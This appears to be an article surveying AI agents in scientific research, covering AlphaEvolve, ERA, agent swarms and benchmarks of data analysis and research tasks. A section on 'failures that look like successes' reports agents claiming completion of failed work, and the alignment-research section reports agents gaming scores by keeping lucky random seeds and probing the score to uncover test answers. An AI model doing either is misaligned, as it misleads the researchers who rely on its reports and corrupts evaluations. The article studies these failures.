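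AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, changed a single function of up to about 20 lines, needed millions of proposals and gained nothing from a larger model. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of proposals and improves with better models. This suggests that AlphaEvolve relies more on the model's knowledge, and less on the number of proposals, than FunSearch did.

### AlphaEvolve's results

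AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The textbook method needs 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, which had been the best known in this setting for 56 years, needs 49. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. In each case the evaluator could check a construction by calculation.

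Novikov and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of Gemini. Training consists largely of multiplying huge matrices, and a small program called a kernel breaks each multiplication into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on the hardware. Engineers had written a rule for choosing it, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better one while the evaluator timed each candidate on real chips. The rule affects only the tile size, so a bad rule could slow the kernel but not make its answers wrong. The team used half of the matrix shapes for the search and kept the other half for testing.

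The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel had taken up about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only that much. Still, saving 1% of a very expensive training run is worthwhile, and the search took days, where engineers would have needed months. It was also a small case of recursive self-improvement, since Gemini helped make its own training cheaper, though engineers chose the kernel and defined success.

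AlphaEvolve also produced a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources. It removed unnecessary parts from a chip circuit as well, but the ordinary design software independently found the same saving at a later stage.

### Google's system for scientific software

Answers to many scientific questions can also be scored. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, call a program "empirical software" if its purpose is to maximise a measurable score, usually its fit to observations. Their system, which Google has since named Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), arranges candidate programs in a tree. Each new program branches off an existing one, and the system divides its search between branches that score well and branches it has hardly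 explored. On 16 practice contests from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, this tree search did much better than taking the best of 1,000 separate answers from the language model.

ERA can also use published ideas. A user can supply a paper, or the system can search for relevant research, and a summary is added to the instructions for writing code. Aygün and colleagues tested this on a problem in genetics. Laboratories measure gene activity in single cells, but differences in their equipment and procedures make the same type of cell look different across datasets. Nearly 300 existing tools are designed to remove those differences without erasing real biological ones. ERA's best program beat the best published method on a public leaderboard by 14%. At attempt 429, ERA had combined two existing methods, using one to correct the data before the other matched similar cells.

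In all, 40 of the 87 methods that ERA implemented beat everything on the leaderboard. They did not do equally well:

| Source of the idea | Methods tried | Beat every published method |
|---|---|---|
| Ten existing methods, and one run with no advice | 11 | 6 |
| Pairs of those 11 combined | 55 | 29 |
| Gemini Deep Research, which searches and summarises sources | 9 | 4 |
| AI Co-Scientist, which generates hypotheses | 12 | 1 |

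Most of the success came from refining and combining methods that people had invented. Only one of the 12 ideas from the system designed to produce new hypotheses did as well, although 12 is a small sample and bold ideas usually fail more often. The experts had arguably already done the most creative part, but researchers routinely combine known methods and get credit for it, and nobody on the leaderboard had combined these two in this way.

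ERA forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions for the 2024–25 season after the season had ended. Its average error score was 26, compared with 29 for the combined forecast of the expert teams that work with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The experts had made their forecasts in real time, so the comparison somewhat favors ERA. *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2026) offers better evidence, reporting that the system's forecasts now rank at or near the top of the CDC's public leaderboards for flu, COVID-19 and another respiratory virus, RSV.

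ERA also wrote a routine for difficult integrals. The team collected 38 integrals that a standard program gets wrong, used 19 to guide the search, and kept the other 19 for the test. The routine came within 3% of the correct value on 17 of the 19 test integrals.

### Dividing the work among agents

An evaluator can't score a research question or a literature review, so other designs have agents check each other's work. One agent proposes an idea, another criticises it and a third may review the finished result. The agents are often the same language model given different instructions and documents.

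*Agent Laboratory* (2025) describes a system that takes a person's research idea through three stages, literature review, experiments and writing, to produce code and a report. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), agents with the roles of a PhD student, a postdoc and a professor share the work, and a paper cost about $2.33 with GPT-4o. Researchers in the evaluation found that human feedback at each stage significantly improved the results. AI Co-Scientist uses separate agents to generate hypotheses, rank them and read the literature, and it states the hypotheses and the standards for judging them in ordinary language.

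A reviewer helps only if it catches errors that the proposer misses. Suppose 30 of every 100 results are wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones and accepts all the correct ones. It accepts 70 correct results and six wrong ones, so about 8% of the accepted results are wrong. A second reviewer with the same skill but independent judgement would catch most of those six and reduce the figure to under 2%. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and has the same blind spots, the figure stays at 8%. Using a fresh agent as the reviewer keeps it from simply following the proposer's train of thought, but doesn't remove mistakes that come from the model's training.

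A swarm is a large group of agents that work on a problem together, often for days. Gusev and Bernal Neira's swarm received short instructions, papers and tools. The agents supported their results with a proof or a calculation where they could, and a fresh agent reviewed every result. Other swarms have been far larger. For a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026, an Anthropic model generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about 60 other agents. For a result on the equations of fluid flow in September, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours.

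### How much structure helps

Developers disagree about how much of this organisation is useful. Gusev and Bernal Neira had built more elaborate research tools before their experiment, and they report that the simple procedure succeeded where those tools had not. This is one team's experience, not a controlled comparison, and better models may explain part of the difference. They argue that if something so simple produces research worth reviewing, better methods should produce more, and they don't recommend their procedure as the best or cheapest.

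Other developers put more emphasis on the harness. In *R&D-Agent*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) present a systematic way to design one and report that the resulting agent won medals in 35.1% of the contests in one benchmark, the top result at the time. That score doesn't separate the harness's contribution from the model's, but other teams have made more direct comparisons. When Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time, including the store of earlier programs and the background information in the instructions, each removal worsened the results. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source search system that beat two others on six of nine problems with matched settings and budgets. In finance, Lim, Muthuraman and Sury (2026) found in *QRAFTI* that an agent did better on multi-step research when it planned, checked its work and used prepared tools than when it only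 wrote code as it went along.

Developers ran all of these tests on their own designs, but some of the comparisons are direct, and the harness very likely makes some difference. The Co-STEER experiment gives some evidence about which parts of it matter. Four of the five rival methods gave the model instructions on how to work, such as to reason step by step, to plan first or to reflect on its errors. All four had lower average correlations than the fifth, which only gave the model some relevant examples. The test was small and the model is old, but the result fits the idea that a harness helps most when it provides information that the model lacks, such as a score, an error message or a worked example. Instructions about how to think are more likely to become unnecessary, or a hindrance, as models improve.

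The underlying model also limits what a harness can achieve. On RD2Bench's formulas, GPT-3.5 had an average correlation of 0.25, less than half of GPT-4-turbo's under the same conditions. Yang, Chen and colleagues found that Co-STEER's gains levelled off as it practised, and attributed this to the underlying model.

### What agents add and what people still supply

These agents can do several things that the older machines could not. They read the literature, as ERA did when it worked from the papers behind existing methods and implemented one that had no public code. They write their own programs, while Adam's team had to write software for each stage of its research. They recover from many of their own errors. They also move between fields with little preparation. ERA worked on genetics, epidemics, satellite images, zebrafish brain activity, general forecasting and integrals, whereas Adam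 could study only the growth of yeast.

People still make important contributions to every design:

| Design | What people supply | What the agents do |
|---|---|---|
| RD-Agent | A dataset and a measure of success | Propose, code and revise experiments |
| Co-STEER | A list of methods, data and some expert solutions | Choose the order and write the code |
| AlphaEvolve | A problem, a starting program and an evaluator | Search for better programs |
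| ERA | A problem and a score; sometimes ideas or papers | Find and combine methods, and write software |
| Agent Laboratory | A research idea; optional feedback | Review literature, run experiments and write a report |
| Gusev and Bernal Neira's swarm | A topic or field, papers and tools | Choose questions, pursue them and review the results |

Writing a good evaluator can take a lot of expertise. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. They often learned what they should have asked for only after seeing what the system did with their first request. Outside mathematicians, including Terence Tao, suggested many of the problems on which AlphaEvolve made its discoveries and advised on how to present those problems to the system.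 AlphaEvolve can't work on problems that need experiments by hand, because its evaluator has to be a program.

The swarm needed the least preparation, and its agents chose their own questions within the topic. But it had no evaluator to settle whether a result was correct, new and useful, so much of the experts' work came at the end. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that they would need months to fully review what the agents produced in a few weeks.

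## Tests of data analysis and workflow execution

Much of research consists of tasks with a goal that has already been set, such as cleaning data, fitting a model, running a simulation or getting another group's code to run. On several tests of these tasks, agents went from failing most of them to passing most of them within two years, and on one test this took only a few months. When agents still fail, they often present the work as finished.

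### Competitions with human scores to beat

*MLE-bench*, which OpenAI released in October 2024, consists of 75 past Kaggle contests. In one, the agent must write a program that can tell icebergs from ships in satellite radar images. It receives instructions and labelled images, and usually has up to 24 hours to write and train its own models and submit predictions for images whose labels it hasn't seen. A script scores the predictions and compares the result with the original entrants' scores. The main measure is the share of contests in which the agent would have won at least a bronze medal, which requires finishing in the top 40% in contests with fewer than 250 teams and in the top 10% in those with 1,000 or more.

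The first five rows below come from the leaderboard in OpenAI's *MLE-Bench* repository. The last two come from *ScienceFlow* (2026), which describes an agent built at Huawei.

| Date | Agent | Language model | Contests with a medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 17.1% |
| May 2025 | RD-Agent | o1-preview | 22.4% |
| August 2025 | RD-Agent | o3 and GPT-4.1 | 30.2% |
| September 2025 | RD-Agent | GPT-5 | 35.1% |
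| December 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 56.4% |
| February 2026 | Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 64.4% |
| August 2026 | ScienceFlow | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.2% |

AIDE and the first RD-Agent entry used the same model, so RD-Agent's five-point lead probably came from its harness. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) also raised the medal rate on the 22 easiest contests from 39.6% to 47.7% by improving how an agent searches among candidate programs.

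ScienceFlow's main addition is that it saves the whole state of the work, including code, data and trained models, so the agent can return to any saved state when a line of work stalls. In the iceberg contest, training more neural networks eventually stopped helping, so the agent went back to an earlier state and trained a model based on decision trees on features that the networks had extracted. Over the whole run, its prediction error on validation data fell from 0.11 to 0.06. When the developers removed the ability to return to saved states, the medal rate on the 22 easiest contests fell from 80% to 67%.

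Some higher scores are less reliable. One entry on OpenAI's leaderboard scores 77.8%, but OpenAI marks it as using known leaks of the test answers. Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026), in *Praxist*, report 80.0% for their own system, but for each contest they counted the attempt with the best official test score among those that passed their integrity check. Choosing an entry after seeing the test results gave their system an advantage. Their comparison run may be more informative. In it, Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose harness, won medals in 73.3% of the contests with Claude Opus 4.8. This was a single pass through the contests, on faster chips than OpenAI recommends, but it suggests that an agent no longer needs a harness designed for contests to do well in them.

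Medals are also a crude measure. *MLE-World* (2026) cites a contest on recognising cactuses in aerial photographs, where 150 teams share a perfect score of 1, so an agent that scores 0.99996 wins no medal. The comparison with people is inexact because Kaggle keeps its test answers secret, and OpenAI had to make a new test set from part of the public training data. Contestants' solutions are often public, so a model may have been trained on them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own AI engineering benchmark gives o1-preview top marks*, OpenAI ran a plagiarism detector on the agents' submissions and did experiments to look for contamination.

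### Rerunning published research

CORE-Bench, which researchers at Princeton University published in 2024, tests whether an agent can reproduce published results. Its 270 tasks come from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The agent receives a paper's code and data and must answer questions about the output, such as a model's accuracy. At the hardest level, it must work out which software to install and which command to run. An evaluator compares the agent's answers with those from a working copy of the code.

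Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the best score at this level rose from 21% in 2024 to 78% with a model from late 2025, and that the maintainers then declared the benchmark solved. The model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored only 42% in the maintainers' own harness but 78% in Claude Code. The maintainers then checked the answers by hand, found that the evaluator had rejected some correct ones, and revised the score to 95%. Most of the failures in the 42% run therefore came from the harness and the evaluator.

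Reproducing a paper's results is useful because published code often fails to run on another computer. But an agent can reproduce the numbers exactly without noticing that the analysis was unsound.

### Workflows from working scientists

Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark led by researchers at Stanford University, takes its tasks from scientists' own work. In one task, the agent gets a written protocol and satellite images of 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet, and has to classify how each lake drained. In another, it has to write a formal proof of a mathematical inequality. Each task has its own tests, which check the files the agent delivers.

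Terminal-Bench received 920 proposals and included 70 tasks in its first release, in August 2026. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from May, solved 10.5% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 5, the best model at launch, solved 30%. By late October, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* page listed two September models with higher scores, Claude Opus 5.5 at 63.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 68.1%. GPT-6 Astra solved about 80% of the mathematical tasks and about 60% of those in the life and physical sciences.

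Part of this rise may come from how the reviewers chose the tasks. They calibrated the first release against Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and kept tasks on which those models did poorly. A new model with different weaknesses would do better on such a selection even if it were no stronger overall. This effect seems unlikely to explain a score that more than doubled, especially since two companies' models improved by similar amounts.

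Scores also depend on who runs the test. Gusev and Bernal Neira quote the developers' own figures of 65% for GPT-6 Astra and 53% for Claude Fable 5.1, but Snorkel AI lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 40%. This 13-point difference for the same model is a good reason not to read much into small gaps between models.

### Finishing the whole job

*FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter standard to 97 complete workflows from six areas, including quantum chemistry, materials and the life sciences. In one task, the agent receives 18 microscope images of cells closing a wound, taken at three times in two groups. It must measure the gap in each image, calculate how fast the gap closes, compare the groups statistically, and deliver a script, two tables, two charts and a report. The agent passes only if it meets every requirement, which in practice means scoring at least 99.9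 out of 100.

The best configurations were GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness and Grok 4.6 in Claude Code. Each finished 20 of the 97 workflows (20.6%), although their average scores were 87.9 and 86.6. A gap like this can arise when finishing a job means meeting every requirement. If a job has 20 requirements and an agent meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all of them only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. If it meets each one 99% of the time, that rises to 82%. A modest gain in reliability can therefore greatly increase the number of finished jobs. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

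A strict rule also penalizes a missing label as much as a wrong result. On the six electrochemistry and environment tasks, one configuration averaged 94.9 points, but no configuration passed any of them. Either the agents share a weakness or the grading requires something that a competent chemist might also leave out.

Real projects are also difficult because a request usually depends on earlier decisions. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) took 75 requests from researchers' actual sessions with agents and left the outdated files and failed attempts in place. GPT-6.1 Sol met every requirement in 66.2% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 56.9%, while the other five models scored below 40%. Three of those five would have passed about 69% of the tasks if the grader had checked only the requested output and general good practice, but they passed between 28% and 40% when it also checked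 requirements from earlier decisions and existing files.

In one of these tasks, the agent had to repair a program that had stopped training a neural network. Two attempts got the training running again, but one also changed how the program handled coordinates and measured errors, so it no longer followed the method in the paper the project was based on. Lin and colleagues also mention LongDS-Bench, which tests long analyses by turning data-analysis notebooks into dialogues in which the results build up from one step to the next.

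### Failures that look like successes

Su and colleagues searched the final messages of 970 Claude Code runs, across ten models, for words that claim completion. They found such words in 75.5% of the 849 failed runs and 90.1% of the 121 successful ones. A claim of completion was therefore weak evidence of success. Of the runs that ended with one, 14.5% passed, compared with 12.5% of all runs.

Some of the 641 messages were probably honest. Word matching also counts messages that claim completion but then list the work's faults, and some runs missed the strict standard by only a detail. But words claiming completion also appeared in 61% of the runs that scored below 50 out of 100, and a missing detail can't explain a score that low.

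*Plausible but Wrong* (2026), a smaller study in astrophysics, found the same problem. Its agent completed all five attempts at a task on the galaxy NGC 3198, but its estimates scored 0.05 for agreement with published values, compared with 0.97 on a task about exploding stars. On the NGC 3198 task and the other three tasks of its type, the agent also failed the study's test of whether an agent is open about its failures.

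Agents often check whether their code ran and their files exist, but neglect to check whether the result fits the evidence. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) found this in *SciWorkBench*, which tested agents on 98 tasks with raw or imperfect data. The best average score was 57.4 out of 100. *OSWorld-Science* (2026), a test of agents that operate scientific software, describes a similar fault in simulations, where an agent runs several checks but never compares the result with the error the task allows. In four failed runs on fluid-flow tasks, the agent delivered numbers that did not come from the required simulation.

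Hidden failures take more time to fix than visible ones because people have to find them first. Suppose a researcher gives an agent 100 analyses, each of which would take her five hours, and the agent gets 80 right. If it flags the 20 failures, she spends 100 hours redoing them. If it reports success on all 100, she also has to check every one. At two hours each, the checking adds 200 hours, for a total of 300. That is three times as much work, though still less than the 500 hours she would need to do all the analyses herself.

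If she skips the checks instead, 20 wrong results go into whatever she does next. If a conclusion depends on five of the analyses, the chance that all five are right is about 33% (0.8⁵). A visible failure stops the work where it went wrong, but a hidden one may come to light months later, when another experiment fails and nobody knows which earlier results to doubt.

### Correct code and a wrong conclusion

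An analysis can also run without error and still mislead. In one MLE-bench contest, the task is to write a program that predicts which online requests for a free pizza succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quarter of 4,000 requests succeeded. An agent trains a model on 3,000 of the requests and tests it on the remaining 1,000, and the model predicts every outcome correctly. The agent concludes that a request's wording and the poster's history determine whether strangers will help.

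The code has no bugs, the training and test requests don't overlap, and anyone who reruns the program gets the same result. But one column of the data holds the username of the person who gave the pizza, if known. Only a successful request has a giver, so a username in that column shows that the request succeeded. Testing on unseen requests doesn't reveal the problem, because the column is in the test data too.

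A careful analyst would check when each piece of information became available and remove whatever nobody could have known when the request was posted. Suppose the accuracy then falls to 76%. A program that always predicts failure would be right 75% of the time, so the model has learned almost nothing about what persuades people. The first model would also be useless in practice, because a new request has no giver yet and the model would therefore predict that every new request will fail.

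OpenAI lists the leak from this column among the benchmark's known flaws, says that it makes perfect prediction trivial, and recommends dropping the contest. While the contest remains in the benchmark, an agent that uses the column can win a medal, and one that recognises the leak and avoids the column will probably score lower.

Kosmos, a system that Edison Scientific released in November 2025, takes a dataset and a broad objective from a user, then analyses the data and reads papers for hours before writing a report. Its developers asked scientists to judge the accuracy of 102 statements from three of these reports. The scientists accepted 85.5% of the statements about data analysis but only 57.9% of the synthesis statements, which combine several findings into an interpretation.

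The second figure is based on 19 statements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Interpretations are also harder to judge, and some of the rejections may reflect a scientist's own opinion. The difference is still probably real, and it fits the pizza data example, where every calculation was correct but the agent misinterpreted the result. A reader who checks only the calculations in such a report would miss errors in the interpretations, which are the part most likely to be wrong. The figures are for a 2025 system, and newer models may interpret results better.

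### What the tests leave out

In all of these tasks, somebody has already chosen the question. Before the iceberg contest opened, an energy company had decided that telling icebergs from ships was worth a prize, collected the labelled images and picked a measure of error. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledges that MLE-bench covers clear problems with clean data and simple measures of success. The aim of Terminal-Bench is for agents to take over laborious workflows so that scientists have more time to define questions, form hypotheses and interpret results.

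The rules for selecting tasks also exclude most tasks in which an agent would choose what question to study. Terminal-Bench's reviewers accept only tasks whose results can be checked objectively, and Su and colleagues left out tasks whose results are purely a matter of opinion.

In *Act As a Real Researcher*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) come a little closer to testing research taste. They wrote 82 tasks that they considered easy for a researcher but likely to make an agent fail. One group of tasks tests independent judgement, such as recognising a dead end or disagreeing with an instruction. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 77% of that group and, in its best harness, on 68.3% of all the tasks. Knowing when to give up is part of research taste, but the researchers who wrote the tasks had supplied the project and already knew the right answer. Testing how well agents choose projects would require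 giving agents and researchers the same budget, letting them pick their own projects, and waiting to see which ones succeeded.

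## Research tasks scored against experts' own solutions

An agent given a problem and a measure of success may still have to find the method. To test this, researchers take a problem that specialists have already worked on and compare the agent's result with theirs. In tests from 2024 and early 2025, the specialists did better if they had enough time. By October 2026, the best agent was beating the published solution on more than half of the tasks in one large test. Agents mostly do this by adapting and combining known methods, as ERA did in genetics.

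### RE-Bench and PaperBench

RE-Bench, which the AI evaluation organisation METR published in November 2024, has seven tasks in machine-learning research. One is to make a small program for graphics chips run faster. Another is to predict, from cheap experiments on small models, which settings will work best for a larger one. METR had 61 experts attempt the tasks for eight hours at a time. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. (The 32 hours covered several attempts, of which only the best counted.)

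*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) found a similar crossover on longer tasks. Agents had to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from 2024 without seeing the authors' code. Each submission included a script that reran the experiments on a fresh computer, so an agent could not copy the paper's numbers into a file. The team worked with an author of each paper to break the replications into 8,316 small requirements, and a language model marked each one as met or not met.

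Eight people who held or were studying for a PhD in machine learning provided the human baseline. On three of the papers, the best human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. The model was ahead at first, but it made most of its progress in the first hour, and the people overtook it after about 24 hours. Starace and colleagues suggest that people start slowly because they need time to digest the paper.

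The human score is the best of three attempts and o1's is an average, so the comparison somewhat favours the humans. The harness also affected the results: o1's score on all 20 papers rose from 13.2% to 24.4% when the team stopped it from finishing early and told it to work in small steps. The crossover times in both tests apply to models from 2024, and later agents have kept making progress for much longer.

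### How FrontierCS 2 tests for new methods

Replicating a paper shows that an agent can carry out someone else's idea. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to come up with a better one. It has 48 tasks from 13 areas of computer science, including databases, cryptography and robotics. In all but one, the agent gets the code that researchers released with a paper, with the part that implemented the paper's contribution deleted. The agent has to write the missing functions, and it can see where they belong because the rest of the program still calls them. The deleted code serves as the human baseline.

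One task comes from a method for generating video faster. Video models spend most of their time on attention, a calculation that relates each part of the video to the others. The method calculates attention exactly in the places where an estimate would be least accurate, and estimates it elsewhere. Mang and colleagues deleted the routines that choose those places and the routines that make the estimates. To pass, the agent's version must take at most 96% as long as the original, and three measures of image quality must stay within narrow limits set from the original's results.

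The agent has five hours and can submit versions of its code as it works. A judge program runs each version on a set of development cases and returns a score, along with the number of cases that meet each threshold. The agent never sees the judge's code, the deleted code or the final test, which adds new cases. It has no internet access, so it can't download the deleted code. At the end, the agent chooses one version, and the judge runs only that version on the final test.

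A run passes only if the chosen version meets the threshold for every measure in every case. An exact copy of the authors' code would fail the video task, because it would not be 4% faster. This rule reduces the risk of contamination, because a model that remembers the published method still has to improve on it.

Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the 48 tasks (58%), and each of the other 11 agents passed fewer than half. Other agents passed four of the 20 tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 failed, and no agent passed the other 16. Each agent attempted each task only once, so Claude Opus 5.5's true pass rate on tasks like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 72%.

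The agents had some advantages over the original researchers. They could see from the gap in the code where an improvement was possible, which the researchers had to discover. The researchers may also have stopped once their code was good enough to demonstrate the idea, leaving easy gains for an agent that only had to beat it. But the agents had only five hours, and a solution that was better overall could fail because of a single poor result. On the video task, GPT-6 Astra's version was faster than the original on every clip and, on average, closer to the result of the full calculation, but it failed because the image quality was too low on two clips.

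### An idea that the score missed

Another task uses a system for private information retrieval, which lets someone look up a database entry without revealing to the server which entry it was. The user's computer keeps a compact summary of the database and has to update part of that summary after each lookup. In the published system, the server divides the database into groups and sends a parity value (a kind of check number) for every group with each reply. The user's computer needs only one of these values, but requesting that one alone would reveal to the server where the previous lookup had gone.

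A model called Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced the whole list with two checksums. It used a construction from RAID-6 disk arrays, which can rebuild the contents of any two failed disks. A simplified version with ordinary numbers shows why two checksums are enough. Suppose that four groups have the values 5, 3, 8 and 6. The server sends their sum, 22, and a weighted sum, 1×5 + 2×3 + 3×8 + 4×6 = 59. The user's computer knows that its own values can be wrong only for the second and fourth groups. If it calls the correct values *x* and *y*, then

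*x* + *y* = 22 − 5 − 8 = 9

2*x* + 4*y* = 59 − 5 − 24 = 30

which gives *x* = 3 and *y* = 6. The reply contains two numbers however many groups there are. The server always sends the same two sums, so it doesn't learn which group matters.

Most agents passed this task, but no other passing version reduced the data per lookup by nearly as much. The scores did not reflect this difference, because a pass counts the same whether it saves a few bytes or most of them. GPT-6.1 Sol got a slightly higher final score with a far smaller saving. Mang and colleagues found the idea only by reading the agents' code. The mathematics was not new, but the agent made a real, if modest, invention by seeing that a tool for repairing disks could solve a problem in cryptography. The published system did not use the tool this way.

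### Published results in the natural sciences

*NatureBench* (2026) extends the comparison beyond computer science. Its 90 tasks come from papers in *Nature Methods*, *Nature Machine Intelligence* and four related journals, on subjects such as cell biology and molecular design. The agent receives the data and the goal but not the paper's method, and has four hours without web search. The benchmark measures the relative gap

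*g* = (agent's result − published result) ÷ |published result|

with the sign reversed if lower numbers are better. An agent surpasses the paper if *g* is above 0.1, and matches it if *g* is at least zero. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models, surpassed the published result on 17.8% of the tasks and at least matched it on 47.8%.

The 10% margin makes the lower figure hard to interpret. If a paper reports an accuracy of 95%, even a perfect score is only 5.3% better, so no agent could reach the margin. The share of tasks on which Claude Opus 4.7 did at least as well as the specialists is probably more useful.

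*NatureBench* also examines how ten of the agents succeeded. In 45.5% of the successful runs, the agent had turned the scientific question into a standard prediction problem. For example, a biologist might build a model around what is known about how cells develop, while an agent would put the measurements in a table and train a general-purpose program to predict the answer. Only 8.3% of the successes came from alternative methods based on reasoning about the science. *NatureBench* concludes that agents succeed mainly by recasting problems in this way, not by inventing new science. But most of the human solutions in the source papers also adapted established methods to new scientific problems.

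Choosing the wrong method accounted for 45.1% of the failures, and too little time or computing power for 24.4%. Another result suggests that carrying out a method is a bigger obstacle than these figures imply. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the original papers and told it to reproduce their methods, it came within 5% of the published result, or beat it, on only 30 tasks. It had matched or beaten the published result on 33 tasks without the papers.

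### One success in fifteen runs

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, found a similar problem with execution in an older model. They removed the new methods from the code of five machine-learning papers published in 2025 but left in the earlier methods they had improved on. An agent using GPT-5 attempted each task three times. It beat the best earlier method in only one of the 15 runs, and in that run it also beat the paper's own method.

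The agent won because the benchmark averages two measures. Its result was 27% better than the authors' on one and 13% worse on the other, where it was also worse than the earlier method. It would have failed under a rule like FrontierCS 2's, which requires success on every measure. Results from the two benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable, so the rise from one success in 15 to 28 in 48 does not measure progress between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5.

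Garikaparthi and colleagues told the agent the main idea of the missing method to find out whether it lacked ideas or the ability to carry them out. The agent still failed to beat the earlier methods. On one task it understood the idea, which was to generate artificial training data, but its generator never produced any. Its own ideas were also repetitive. In more than 20 runs on another task, every method followed the same basic recipe under a different name.

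*InnovatorBench* (2025) points to some of the same weaknesses. The benchmark has 20 tasks from 14 papers on language models, according to *Interaction as Intelligence Part II* (2025). Agents showed promise on tasks that were mainly coding. They were weaker at managing computing resources, planning over long periods, and designing rewards, the signals used in training to reinforce a model's behaviour.

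### Are the designs new?

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Designs AI*, set out to measure how far agents' methods depart from those that people have published. They collected 327 human entries for six AI tasks, split the methods into steps, and listed the choices that people had made at each step. The distance between two methods is the number of steps at which they differ. This invented example concerns a program that identifies birds in photographs:

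| Step | Human method A | Human method B | Agent's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the image | Crop to the bird | Keep the whole photo | Crop to the bird |
| Extract features | Network trained on photos | Network trained on photos and captions | Network trained on photos and captions |
| Make the decision | One classifier | One classifier | One classifier |

The agent's method differs from each human method in one choice. Nobody had combined these choices before, but people had already made each of them.

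The team tested six agents on the six tasks, with and without a supply of relevant papers. In 10 of the 72 combinations, an agent equalled or beat the best human result, and eight of these were on a single task, recognising emotions in text. Of the methods the agents produced, 45.3% matched a human method at every step, and another 28.4% differed at only one step. The team could describe 96.8% of the agents' methods using the steps it had found in human work. None of the other 3.2% ranked in the top quarter of results for its task.

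This is good evidence that the agents mostly reused and recombined known choices, but weaker evidence that they were less inventive than people. A method counted as outside the human design space only if it didn't fit the existing steps at all, so one that made a new choice within a step still counted as inside. Most new human papers might also fall inside a space built from earlier papers. One could check this by building the space from papers published before, say, 2024 and measuring how far later human methods depart from it.

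The agents also rarely looked for existing methods, searching for them in only two of the 60 combinations with internet access. Yang and colleagues infer that the agents relied mainly on what the models had learned in training. This habit may be easier to change than a lack of creativity, since a harness can require a literature search.

### Agents as alignment researchers

Anthropic has compared agents with people on research into alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. In a study from spring 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, worked on how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. People may face this problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure of success was the "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

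PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score with correct answers − teacher's score)

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong student would reach 80% if it trained on correct answers. If the student reaches 70% after training on the teacher's answers, it has recovered half the gap, so the PGR is 0.5.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents using Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and reached 0.97. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. Their sustained progress over several days was a notable change from earlier results, in which o1 stalled after an hour on PaperBench and GPT-5 after about nine hours on ResearchGym. But the Claude agents shared their findings and could check their scores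 as often as they liked, which makes long efforts more productive.

The comparison favored the agents, which started with the researchers' code and worked about seven times as many hours, assuming the two researchers worked eight-hour days. The agents also exploited the scoring. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score, which revealed the correct answers to a few test questions.

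In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) extended the comparison to ten faults in small language models, including deception, invented facts and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Five agents using Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct each fault, working in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tested each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and received scores on several benchmarks. A monitor rejected methods that copied answers from a stronger model or used the test data.

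The human baseline came from 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that had human submissions, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with an average of 20% for six researchers' methods. This comparison is misleading because it uses the best method from each agent run but the average human method. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

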